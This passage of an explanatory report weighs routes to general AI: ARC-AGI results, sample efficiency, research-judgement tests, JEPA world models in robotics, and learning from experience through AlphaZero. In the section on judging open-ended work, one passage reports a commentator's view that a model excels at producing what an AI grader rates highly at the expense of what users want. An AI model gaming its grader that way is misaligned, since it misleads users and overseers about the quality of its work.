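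A reason based on the models' design is better evidence that they lack an ability. A model with frozen parameters, for example, cannot change them during use, however large it is. But such a reason applies only to models with that design. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest neural networks, with one trainable layer, cannot learn certain easy patterns, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with an additional layer can learn these patterns, and by the 1980s researchers had a good way to train them.

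The training data might also be the cause. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, propose that models are weak where human behaviour reveals little about the brain functions behind it, such as metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), cognitive flexibility and lifelong learning. A finished essay, for example, seldom shows where its writer noticed an argument going wrong. Mineault and colleagues suggest that large sets of brain data, which nobody has collected yet, could supply the missing information. If they are right, more text will not close these gaps, but the same kind of network might close them with different data.

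### Solving unfamiliar problems

The best-known attempt to measure a missing ability is ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence instead as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In simplified form, his formula is

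intelligence = average over tasks of G / (P + E)

- G is the difficulty of generalising, or how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met.
- P stands for priors, the relevant knowledge that the system starts with.
- E stands for experience, the relevant information that it receives while learning.

By Chollet's definition, if two systems reach the same skill at the same tasks, the one that started with less knowledge and needed less practice is more intelligent. The full formula also weights tasks by their value. Chollet defined its quantities by the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do certain jobs. Nobody can compute those lengths in general, so ARC-AGI serves as a practical substitute.

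An ARC-AGI task usually shows three to five pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes one task in which red line segments serve as axes and the solver has to draw cyan shapes symmetrically around them. The solver gets two attempts, and every cell must be right. The rules draw only on knowledge that young children have, such as counting, simple geometry and the fact that objects persist. This keeps P small, and keeping the scored tasks secret is supposed to limit E.

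Version 2, from March 2025, has rules with several steps, each depending on the result of the one before. Version 3, which ARC Prize launched in full in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls and the goal. The score depends partly on how many actions the player takes compared with people.

The table combines results from Vahdati and colleagues, R&D World, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

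| Version | Early results | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (2019) | Below 20 percent until 2024 | 96 percent at $7.17 a task (Gemini 3 Deep Think, by February 2026) |
| 2 (March 2025) | 24 percent at $0.20 a task (winner of the 2025 contest) | 84.6 percent at $13.62 a task (Gemini 3 Deep Think, by February 2026); 91.25 percent (winner of the 2026 contest) |
| 3 (March 2026) | 0.5 percent (Claude Opus 4.6) | 81.2 percent with the standard software (Claude Fable 5.2); 100 percent with an adapter (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

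Costs also fell. OpenAI's o3, which made the breakthrough on version 1, cost about $4,500 a task. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 percent for less than $12 a task. Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of that saving to fewer parallel attempts at each task. They also show that the often-quoted human score of 100 percent comes from panels. The average person who took version 2 solved 60 percent of it, so the best systems now do better than most individuals.

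Chollet was partly right about what would and would not work. Scores on version 1 stayed low for years while developers made pretrained models much larger. In March 2026, the newest pretrained models still did badly on it when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. Scores rose when models began to reason at length, test candidate rules and revise them. ARC Prize (2025) considered such reasoning systems "on par with the invention of LLMs" but still thought AGI would need new ideas. The claim that scaling cannot supply this ability was therefore true of pretraining alone, but not of LLMs as developers now build them.

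Models made faster progress on version 3 of ARC-AGI. In early 2026, Vahdati and colleagues found that every kind of system did two to three times worse on version 2 than on version 1. They took this as a sign of "fundamental limitations in compositional generalization", meaning trouble combining known rules in new ways, and listed interactive learning as unsolved. Results in the spring seemed to support them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. In one common failure, a model correctly saw an action's local effect but still misunderstood how the game worked.

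Models did poorly on ARC-AGI-3 partly because they forgot their earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high once the software kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. In one game, no leading model had passed the first level with the official software, but Sol solved all six levels with these changes. By September, GPT-6 Astra had a nearly perfect score on the benchmark with similar software.

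According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra at its highest setting needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison group was roughly 500 members of the public. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way even after AI could finish the games. Astra was far more expensive, however. Its best run cost $18,817, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted.

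Astra did much worse with the standard software, which carries forward only the notes that a model saves. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. That is demanding, because a person who forgot everything except their notes after each move would probably struggle too. But deciding what to write down is also a skill, and on this evidence Astra was only moderately good at it.

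*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open-source LLM that scored 87 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 76 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with very limited hardware. The agents don't train on the games they are tested on. They form hypotheses about the rules, test them in short bursts, and record in files which ones they have confirmed or ruled out. Frieder attributes the results to many complementary choices in design and training. This counts against what Connell and Livingston called "silver bullet" arguments, which claim that one missing mechanism is holding AI back.

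Two objections remain despite these results. The first is that the winners of the 2025 contest trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles. Secret test tasks prevent memorisation but not practice on similar tasks, and in Chollet's formula such practice raises E and lowers the intelligence implied by a given score. The second is that the games are narrow, with fixed rules and definite goals. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra impressive but expected it to fail often on open-ended tasks in the real world. Version 4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether AI can create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

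It took about five years for a system to solve most of version 1, less than one year for version 2 and about six months for version 3. Anyone who cites a new benchmark as evidence of a lasting gap has to explain why it should last longer than these did.

### Learning from few examples

Astra learned the games in fewer moves than people, but only after training on far more data than any person sees. Sample efficiency is researchers' term for the ability to learn a lot from little data. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, or about 130 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many. This comparison covers only language and leaves out everything the child sees and touches, so it exaggerates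 the difference in total experience.

A common reply is that evolution did part of the child's training. Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped the human brain, while an LLM starts from random numbers. On this view, pretraining has to provide what humans get from both evolution and childhood, so a fair comparison gives an adult and a pretrained model the same new task. Pretrained models can often learn a task from a handful of examples in their input, as GPT-3 showed in 2020. Astra did better than adults on ARC-AGI-3, which makes this kind of comparison.

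The small size of the human genome limits this reply. The genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, or about 750 megabytes in total. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, nearly 200 times as much. Our genes therefore cannot contain anything like a pretrained network, but they could contain a plan for the brain, some drives and a good way of learning. The critics say LLMs lack the last of these.

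Ilya Sutskever said in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he considers the most fundamental thing wrong with them. Evolution might explain why people see and move so well, he said, but reading, mathematics and programming are too recent for it to have prepared us for them, and people still learn them robustly from little data. He compared today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes the best at it. Most people would expect a better career for a student who did well after only 100 hours of practice.

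It isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the architecture. In the first BabyLM Challenge, the best entries did better on the contest's language tests than some models trained on trillions of words, though nobody has made a capable assistant from so little text. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on ARC puzzles alone, for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44 percent of the public evaluation tasks in version 1 but scored only 7 percent on version 2. Faisal reports that a model of 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, has since reached 36 percent on version 2. So small transformers can learn a lot from limited data in a narrow field. We don't yet know whether a large one could learn everything else from so little data.

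Poor sample efficiency might not prevent AGI. A company pays to train a model once and can then run it millions of times, and RL can produce practice data wherever a program can check the result. Poor sample efficiency is a bigger handicap where data is scarce, for instance in a firm with unusual procedures or in research where each experiment takes months. Whether it rules out AGI also depends on the definition. An inefficient learner might qualify if AGI only has to do most cognitive work, but not under ARC Prize's definition, which is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can".

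### Judging open-ended work

The evidence of a gap is stronger for tasks whose answers a computer can't check, which include much professional work, than for puzzles and programs. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their project CRUX tests agents on long, messy tasks. In its first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that the best agents produced when they attempted open-ended AI research. This supports the claim that a chasm exists, but to show that it is growing, the researchers would have to repeat the tests as models improve, which they plan to do.

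*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests one part of research, deciding which of two proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored each one from one to five, discussed their disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. The test uses only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and for which the researchers were strongly confident in their judgements. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' favourite in 60 percent of these pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would do so in 77 percent.

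A score of 60 percent is barely evidence of judgement, because someone tossing a coin for each of the 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 percent 19 times out of 20. Fable 5 was also the best of many models, and the best of many guessers tends to score above chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so progress on those tests has not visibly carried over to this one.

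The experts' 77 percent score is less impressive than it looks, because they agreed with each other only 53 percent of the time before the discussions and the filtering. TASTE therefore covers the minority of cases in which good judges can agree, and on ordinary proposals it may be hard to say what "human level" means. A commenter on the forum LessWrong calculated that the experts had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and added that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web. More effort might raise both scores. The model's weakness also seems uneven, since it scored 69 percent on pairs that answered different research questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

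Other tests of research judgement give similar results. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models found the topics that a field went on to study but seldom the specific approaches it took. This comparison might miss a brilliant proposal that resembled no later paper, but when experts reviewed the proposals without knowing who had written them, the ones unlike any human paper did worst. *SoundnessBench* (2026) found that models are too optimistic when they judge whether a proposed method would work. By contrast, a recent model chose machine learning experiments more efficiently than human experts in TasteVal, perhaps because each experiment quickly gave a numerical result.

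The same weakness can appear in everyday use. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wanted. Mowshowitz adds that the model seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly. If so, training against automatic graders may have improved its scores while worsening its judgement.

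Training on people's ratings could still teach models judgement, but it needs experts who agree, and 53 percent agreement produces very noisy training data. This makes progress harder, though nobody has shown that it is impossible.

### How many researchers share the objection

Critics of scaling often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in March 2025 in a report on the future of AI research. AAAI asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76 percent of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The survey had 475 respondents in all, about two thirds of them at universities and about a fifth in corporate research. They chose to take part, so they may not represent the whole field, and they included few of the people who train the largest models.

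The survey's wording doesn't specify what counts as scaling. Someone who took it to mean larger models and more text could answer "very unlikely" and still expect LLMs with reasoning, tools and memory to reach AGI. Most researchers at the leading companies might give the same answer about pretraining alone. The first well-known reasoning model was six months old when the report came out, and RL with verifiable rewards has grown enormously since. The survey is good evidence that academics doubted the methods of 2024, but it provides little evidence about those of late 2026, which have already overcome some of the weaknesses that respondents could see at the time.

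Sutskever's view is more specific, and it carries weight because he helped start the age of scaling that he says has ended. He argued in the same interview that scaling had appealed to companies because it was a low-risk way to turn money into better models. Now that models are so large, he doubts that another hundredfold increase would transform everything, and he thinks researchers must again look for new ideas, this time with much bigger computers. Many people took this to mean that progress would stall, but Sutskever clarified a few days later that he expected scaling to keep improving models, although "something important" would still be missing.

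Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said of the wider debate that leading researchers disagree less than the headlines suggest. In Brown's summary, nearly all of which Sutskever could accept, most of them think that the current paradigm is enough for a huge economic impact, that AGI probably needs further breakthroughs, and that researchers will probably find these within 20 years. Brown gave continual learning and sample efficiency as common examples of what is missing.

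Results in the year since the interview have favoured scaling, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude. This doesn't refute Sutskever, who predicted continued improvement, and the TASTE results fit his claim that models generalise poorly beyond what they practise. It is also hard to tell how much of the year's progress came from scale and how much from the kind of research he called for. Marcus complained that outsiders know little about how Astra works, and a company that had found one of the missing ideas would have good commercial reasons to keep it secret.

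## World models as a route

Yann LeCun thinks LLMs lack a world model, which he says an intelligent agent needs and defines as something that enables it "to predict the consequences of its own actions", as O'Brien (2026) reports in *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*. For example, a person about to knock a glass off a table can picture it breaking and stop in time. LeCun believes a machine cannot gain this foresight from training on text and has to learn it by observing the world. He left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs in Paris, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs*.

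### Generators and predictors

People also use "world model" for a quite different technology that generates visual scenes. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 turns a text prompt into a photorealistic environment that a user or an AI agent can explore for a few minutes. World Labs, a startup that the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded in 2024, makes Marble, which builds three-dimensional scenes from a prompt. VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world* explains that World Labs represents a scene as millions of tiny mathematical particles, a format called a Gaussian splat.

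A system can generate convincing images without getting the physics right. Transformer quotes World Labs' admission that such systems show "what a viewer would see, not what is". A generated city can therefore look perfect from the air but become incoherent when someone drives through it.

LeCun's kind of world model is a component inside an agent. It outputs a list of numbers describing the state the world would be in after an action, and it does not have to produce pictures. Li separates "renderers", which make worlds that look right, from "simulators", which get the physical structure right, and "planners", which predict what a robot should do. LeCun's route to AGI depends on planning, but models that generate worlds could still help by giving robots places to practise.

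### How the architecture learns

LeCun set out the route in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper from June 2022. LeCun (2022) asked how machines could learn as efficiently as people and animals, and how they could plan at several levels of abstraction. His answer relies on a design called the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An embedding, or code, is a list of numbers that a neural network computes to represent something, such as an image. When a JEPA learns the effects of actions, each training step works like this:

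1. An encoder E turns the present image x into a code, E(x).
2. The encoder also turns the image that actually came next, y, into a code, E(y).
3. A second network, the predictor P, receives E(x) and the action a that the robot took, and guesses E(y).
4. The training program adjusts the networks to bring the guess closer to E(y).

The system never has to generate y, so the encoder can drop details that nobody could predict. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a field, where a model that predicts pixels has to predict the position of every blade of grass, while a JEPA can focus on the path of a moving object.

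This freedom creates a problem. Suppose the encoder gives every image the same code, such as a row of zeros. The predictor can then always answer with zeros and never be wrong, but the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. One remedy is to add a penalty, as in the version that *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) uses. Its training minimises the average of

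‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖² + λR(E)

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted code and the real one. R(E) is a penalty that grows when the codes fail to spread out, and λ sets its weight. The method used for R pushes the codes of many different images towards a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction, which they cannot form if every image gets the same code.

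V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, instead avoids collapse by using a second encoder to produce the target codes. This encoder's parameters are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's, so training cannot directly change the targets to make them easier to predict. Newer versions tend to use the explicit penalty because it makes training simpler. LeWorldModel, which LeCun and others published in March 2026, needs only the two terms above. French Tech Journal reports that it has about 15 million parameters and plans 48 times as fast as alternatives built on large pretrained models.

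Avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee that the codes keep the right information. For example, the thread on a screw may seem like needless detail, but it matters to a robot that has to turn the screw. Randall Balestriero, who has developed JEPA models with LeCun, regards this as the biggest unknown, according to *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), an article for the Chinese site Huxiu. *GURU* (2026), however, cites proofs that a model with the bell-shaped penalty recovers the variables that drive a system, provided that the system's rules stay constant and its randomness takes a simple additive form. Some real settings, such as a kitchen with people in it, may not meet those conditions.

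Danijar Hafner of Google DeepMind, who led the work on Dreamer 4, doubts that such heavy compression is wise. Dreamer 4 is an agent that learned a model of the video game Minecraft from recordings of human players. It learns from pixels but makes its predictions in an abstract space. It learned to mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions, by trying out actions inside this model. So an agent can plan with an internal model without using LeCun's JEPA, and evidence for world models in general does not necessarily support JEPA.

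### Planning by search

Once the model can predict the results of actions, the robot needs a goal, which Assran and colleagues supply as a photograph of the finished task. The encoder turns the photograph into a code, z_g. The planner then looks for the actions a₁ to a_T that minimise

‖P(a₁, …, a_T; z) − z_g‖

where z is the code of the present scene. In words, it looks for the actions whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

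V-JEPA 2 plans each action by sampling 800 possible actions, predicting the result of each and drawing a new sample around the best ones. After ten rounds, the robot carries out the chosen action, takes a new picture and starts again. The robot receives no reward and has no training on the particular task. Each action takes 16 seconds to plan.

For comparison, Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, to plan in the same way. It took four minutes per action, even with a tenth as many samples, and failed every pick-and-place test. This supports LeCun's case for predicting codes instead of pictures, but not decisively, because nobody had reported using Cosmos to control a robot before, and a team that specialised in it might have done better.

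### What the robots have done

Most of V-JEPA 2's training used no robot data. Its encoder, with about a billion parameters, learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the codes of hidden patches. Assran and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained a 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm and records of its movements. They tested the system on arms of the same type in two laboratories absent from the training data. The table compares its success rates with those of Octo, which learned by imitating more than a million robot recordings.

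| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

These are good results for 62 hours of robot data, but each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the 80 percent could easily be 60 or 90 percent in a longer test. Oddly, the robot was better at picking up and placing a box than at merely grasping one. The set-up probably explains some of this. In the pick-and-place test, the system received three photographs in turn, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place, so a person had already divided the task into steps. Assran and colleagues also tried several camera positions before they found one that worked.

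A newer model from Meta needs less of this help. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of up to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 types of robot and gave them only one photograph, of the final state. On a real arm, the largest model succeeded in 67 percent of attempts at grasping, 50 percent at lifting and 27 percent at pick-and-place. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

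Zholus and colleagues also ran π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and written instructions and outputs movements. Models of this type build on LLM technology, the route LeCun calls a dead end. π0.5 succeeded in 53 percent of attempts at pick-and-place, the hardest of the three tasks, which was about twice the rate of the largest RoboJEPA model. The comparison is loose, because π0.5 worked from text and had extra training on data from this type of arm. It succeeded in only 5 percent of grasping attempts and never lifted an object. Zholus and colleagues suspect that it failed at lifting because its training data rarely contained the word "lift".

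AMI Labs has shown less. Its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, said in September 2026 that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

### Whether predicting text can produce a world model

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports LeCun's view that models which predict one token after another, as LLMs do, lack world models "in principle", and notes that other researchers dispute this. Researchers have tested the claim by training small transformers on sequences from a world that the researchers fully understand, then looking for a representation of that world inside the network.

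*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "E3, D3", without ever seeing a board or a rule. After 20 million randomly generated games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time. It had not simply memorised the games, because a model trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02 percent of the time.

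To test whether the model represented the board, Li and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate network that uses the model's internal numbers to classify each square as black, white or empty. The probe misclassified about 1.7 percent of squares, compared with about 26 percent when it used numbers from an untrained model. A probe might find information that the model never uses, so they also altered the internal numbers to turn one disc from white to black. The model's predictions changed to moves that would be legal on the altered board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found similar board representations in seven language models.

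A study of New York seemed to show that a model can give good directions without learning an accurate map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path 97 percent of the time. But when a program replaced 1 percent of its turns with other legal turns, the share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 percent. With 10 percent of turns replaced, it fell to 8 percent. Vafa and colleagues also used the routes from one of the models to draw a map of the city, which contained streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist.

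The training data explains much of the disagreement. A model can learn to predict the best routes without learning much about what lies around them. Another of the Manhattan models learned from random walks instead of efficient routes, and random detours on 10 percent of turns did not hurt its performance. When Vafa and colleagues retested the Othello models, the one trained on random games did well, while the one trained on championship games usually failed to recognise that two openings had led to the same board. Baumgartner (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found the same pattern in simple grids. Models that learned from exploration formed a map, while models that learned from shortest paths formed a procedure that depended on the route taken.

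Even the claim that the model's map is incoherent now looks doubtful. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the inside of the random-walk model, whose routes had produced the strange drawing. They could identify 99.6 percent of the intersections from its internal numbers, and for 89 percent of the moves they tested, they could also recover which intersection came next. Most of the model's mistakes occurred because thousands of intersections share a small part of the network. On long, unusual journeys, the signal for the right intersection fades and the model confuses it with others. Strengthening that signal made most kinds of error much rarer. However, this explanation concerns the random-walk model, and the models that failed after small detours were trained on shortest routes.

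There is a similar example in physics. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a transformer that predicted planetary orbits accurately but produced a nonsensical law of gravity when researchers fine-tuned it to predict forces. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues traced the failure to the model's design. The original model split each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training to stop small errors from growing. The transformer then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it represented Newton's forces.

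These results show that sequence prediction can produce a world model, but they are consistent with a weaker version of LeCun's claim, that prediction does not reliably produce a good one. Liu and colleagues had to choose a design that suited gravity, and they already knew the law they were looking for. Nobody can tailor a design in this way to everything an LLM reads about. Most text is also more like championship games than random ones, because it records what people chose to do or say and seldom what would have happened otherwise.

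Evidence about full-sized LLMs is thinner. In tests by Vafa and colleagues, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle when the clues determined the answer. But when two sets of clues left exactly the same seatings possible, it often accepted different further clues after one set than after the other. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) reports that success at mazes depends heavily on how researchers write the maze down, which suggests that the models do not always convert it into the same internal map. Leading models now also train on images, so a limit on learning from text alone would not apply to them.

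### The shortage of data

LeCun often points out that a four-year-old has been awake for only about 16,000 hours and already understands a lot about objects. V-JEPA 2 had more than 60 times as many hours of video, yet a robot using it failed to grasp a box three times out of four. The comparison is partly unfair because the child could also touch things, whereas the encoder was trained only on video. Even so, the new architecture has not yet delivered the efficient learning that was the main reason for proposing it.

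More scale helps, as it does for LLMs. Zholus and colleagues fitted a scaling law to their smaller models and used it to predict the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models closely:

L(C) = F + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

Here C is the computing power used in training, L is the error in predicted codes over nine steps, and F is the part of that error that more computing power does not remove. A, α and γ are fitted constants. For real robot video, the constants imply that at 10²² operations, more computing power could remove less than a tenth of the error, and that a tenfold increase would remove about two thirds of this removable part.

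The largest run used 9.5 × 10²² operations, roughly a two-hundredth of what GPT-4's training needed, yet Zholus and colleagues say it was already close to the limit for its data and training method. However, they lowered F by training the models to predict ten steps ahead instead of two and by using sharper images. More varied data might lower it further.

Such data is hard to get. Ordinary video is plentiful but does not record the forces and movements behind what it shows. Zholus and colleagues combined 23 public collections and got 6,692 hours of recordings that included the robot's actions, about nine months of continuous operation by one robot. Transformer reports that startups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. The head of Odyssey, one of these startups, describes today's general-purpose world models as "sort of GPT-2 equivalents".

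Generated worlds could fill the gap, which is why *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #5* expects them to matter for robotics. A robot could practise in a million synthetic kitchens at little cost, but it would also learn the generator's mistakes. If a glass sometimes passes through the table in these kitchens, the robot's world model will include that possibility.

### From moving cups to general intelligence

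The robot results cover tasks that last seconds or minutes. Longer plans are harder because prediction errors build up and the number of possible plans grows exponentially. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 plans of five steps and 10 billion plans of ten. People plan in large steps, such as "fly to Paris", and work out the small movements later. LeCun's 2022 paper proposed stacking JEPAs so that higher levels predict further ahead in less detail, but none of the robot systems described above works this way. Hafner also names this kind of planning as the main gap.

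AMI Labs hopes that the same approach will extend to abstract goals such as entering a new market. That would require representations of customers, laws and competitors, and nobody has shown that a model trained on video can learn them. In an article translated by 蒋, Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, says that human world models include causes at many levels and other people's minds, and he doubts that scaling up present world models will reproduce this. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute worries that "world model" is becoming a label for whatever AI still lacks. LeCun presents the world model as one essential part of an intelligent system, so success in robotics would not by itself show that world models lead to AGI.

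### Milestones

The easiest milestones to date are improvements on tasks that researchers already measure. In RoboJEPA's simulated kitchens, abilities appeared in order as training grew:

| Ability | Approximate training compute (operations) |
|---|---|
| Moving the arm to a target | 10²⁰ |
| Moving while holding an object | 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Going around an obstacle | 10²¹ to 10²² |
| Pushing an object towards a target | 10²² |

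A laboratory planning a larger run can forecast the run's prediction error and, from that, roughly how well the model will do at these tasks. But it cannot predict the next row of the table, because Zholus and colleagues found each threshold only after a model had crossed it.

Household work in unfamiliar homes is a more meaningful milestone, but it needs a stricter definition before anyone can forecast a date for it. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed π0.5 cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, so a forecast of "household tasks in unseen homes" could already count as fulfilled. A useful definition would specify the chores, the number of homes, the success rate and how often a person may step in. Hafner believes that the basic method is now known and only data, computing power and deployment are missing. If he is right, a published series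 of such tests could show a trend within a few years. The tests might also show a vision-language-action model reaching the milestone first, which would be a success for robotics but would count against LeCun's view.

An AI system that learned to drive in a matter of hours would test his central idea more directly. Florida requires learners to log 50 hours of supervised driving, whereas Waymo's cars have covered more than 200 million miles, though that total includes ordinary service and is not the minimum they needed to learn. The milestone has to specify whether earlier training counts. For example, V-JEPA 2 learned to control a robot arm from 62 hours of robot data, but only after training on a million hours of video. No public series of results shows how much driving experience AI systems need as they improve, so there is no trend for predicting when they will reach this milestone.

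The available dates for AMI Labs are judgements about a company. The encyclopedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* says that the company does not expect a saleable product for around five years. FutureSearch puts the median date of its first public release at March 2028 and gives a 21 percent chance that a world model will beat the leading LLMs on a real benchmark by 2028. A win on a robotics benchmark would be little evidence of progress towards AGI. Success at planning a research project or running a business would be much stronger evidence, but the route has no agreed test for either.

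## Learning from experience as a route

Rich Sutton and David Silver think a machine should learn mostly by acting, rather than mostly by watching videos as V-JEPA 2 did. Silver, a former student of Sutton's, led DeepMind's research on reinforcement learning from 2013 until he left to run his own company in early 2026. Both believe that intelligence comes from an agent's own interaction with the world, and that relying on human data limits how capable a system can become.

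### The case against human data

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give three reasons to expect such a limit. First, useful text is in short supply. Second, text cannot contain a theorem or technology that nobody has discovered. Third, a model rewarded for answers that look right to people cannot learn a better strategy that those people fail to appreciate. For example, an expert who scores cake recipes by reading them teaches a model to write recipes that experts like. Silver and Sutton would instead let the model learn from whether people enjoyed the cake. They call such a reward "grounded" because it measures the result of an action.

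In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton imagine agents that learn from one continuous stream of events over years, instead of handling separate conversations. A health assistant could follow a person's sleep and heart rate for months and change its advice based on the results. The user would still set the goal, such as "improve my fitness", and a separate network would turn it into a reward calculated from heart rate, sleep and steps. Feedback from the user would adjust the calculation.

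One of their examples is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. This supports the claim that practice can take a system beyond its human examples. But AlphaProof used RL with verifiable rewards, as LLM developers now do, so its success also supports extending current models. The limit, if there is one, applies to imitation and human ratings, and nobody has shown that it also applies to a model that starts with human text and then practises.

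Silver and Sutton partly agree, writing that today's technology, with well-chosen algorithms, is already a good enough foundation. Their definition of learning by trial and error includes adapting to feedback in a model's input without changing its parameters, so an LLM agent with a good memory could meet it. Learning from experience becomes a separate route if the agent must learn without human data, as Silver's company intends, or if its parameters must keep changing for as long as it runs, as Sutton's new laboratory intends.

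### What AlphaZero did

The best evidence for learning without human data is AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017. Given only the rules of each game, it started by playing at random and reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

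AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, which estimates the result of the game from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Before each move in training, the program runs 800 simulations. Each follows a line of play ahead from the current position, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The share of simulations that chose each move gives a new set of probabilities, π. These are usually better than the network's first guess, because the search has looked ahead. The program chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

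(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains the network to predict the result, and the second trains it to predict, without searching, the moves that the search took 800 simulations to find. The last term keeps the parameters small, and c sets its strength. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better moves to learn from.

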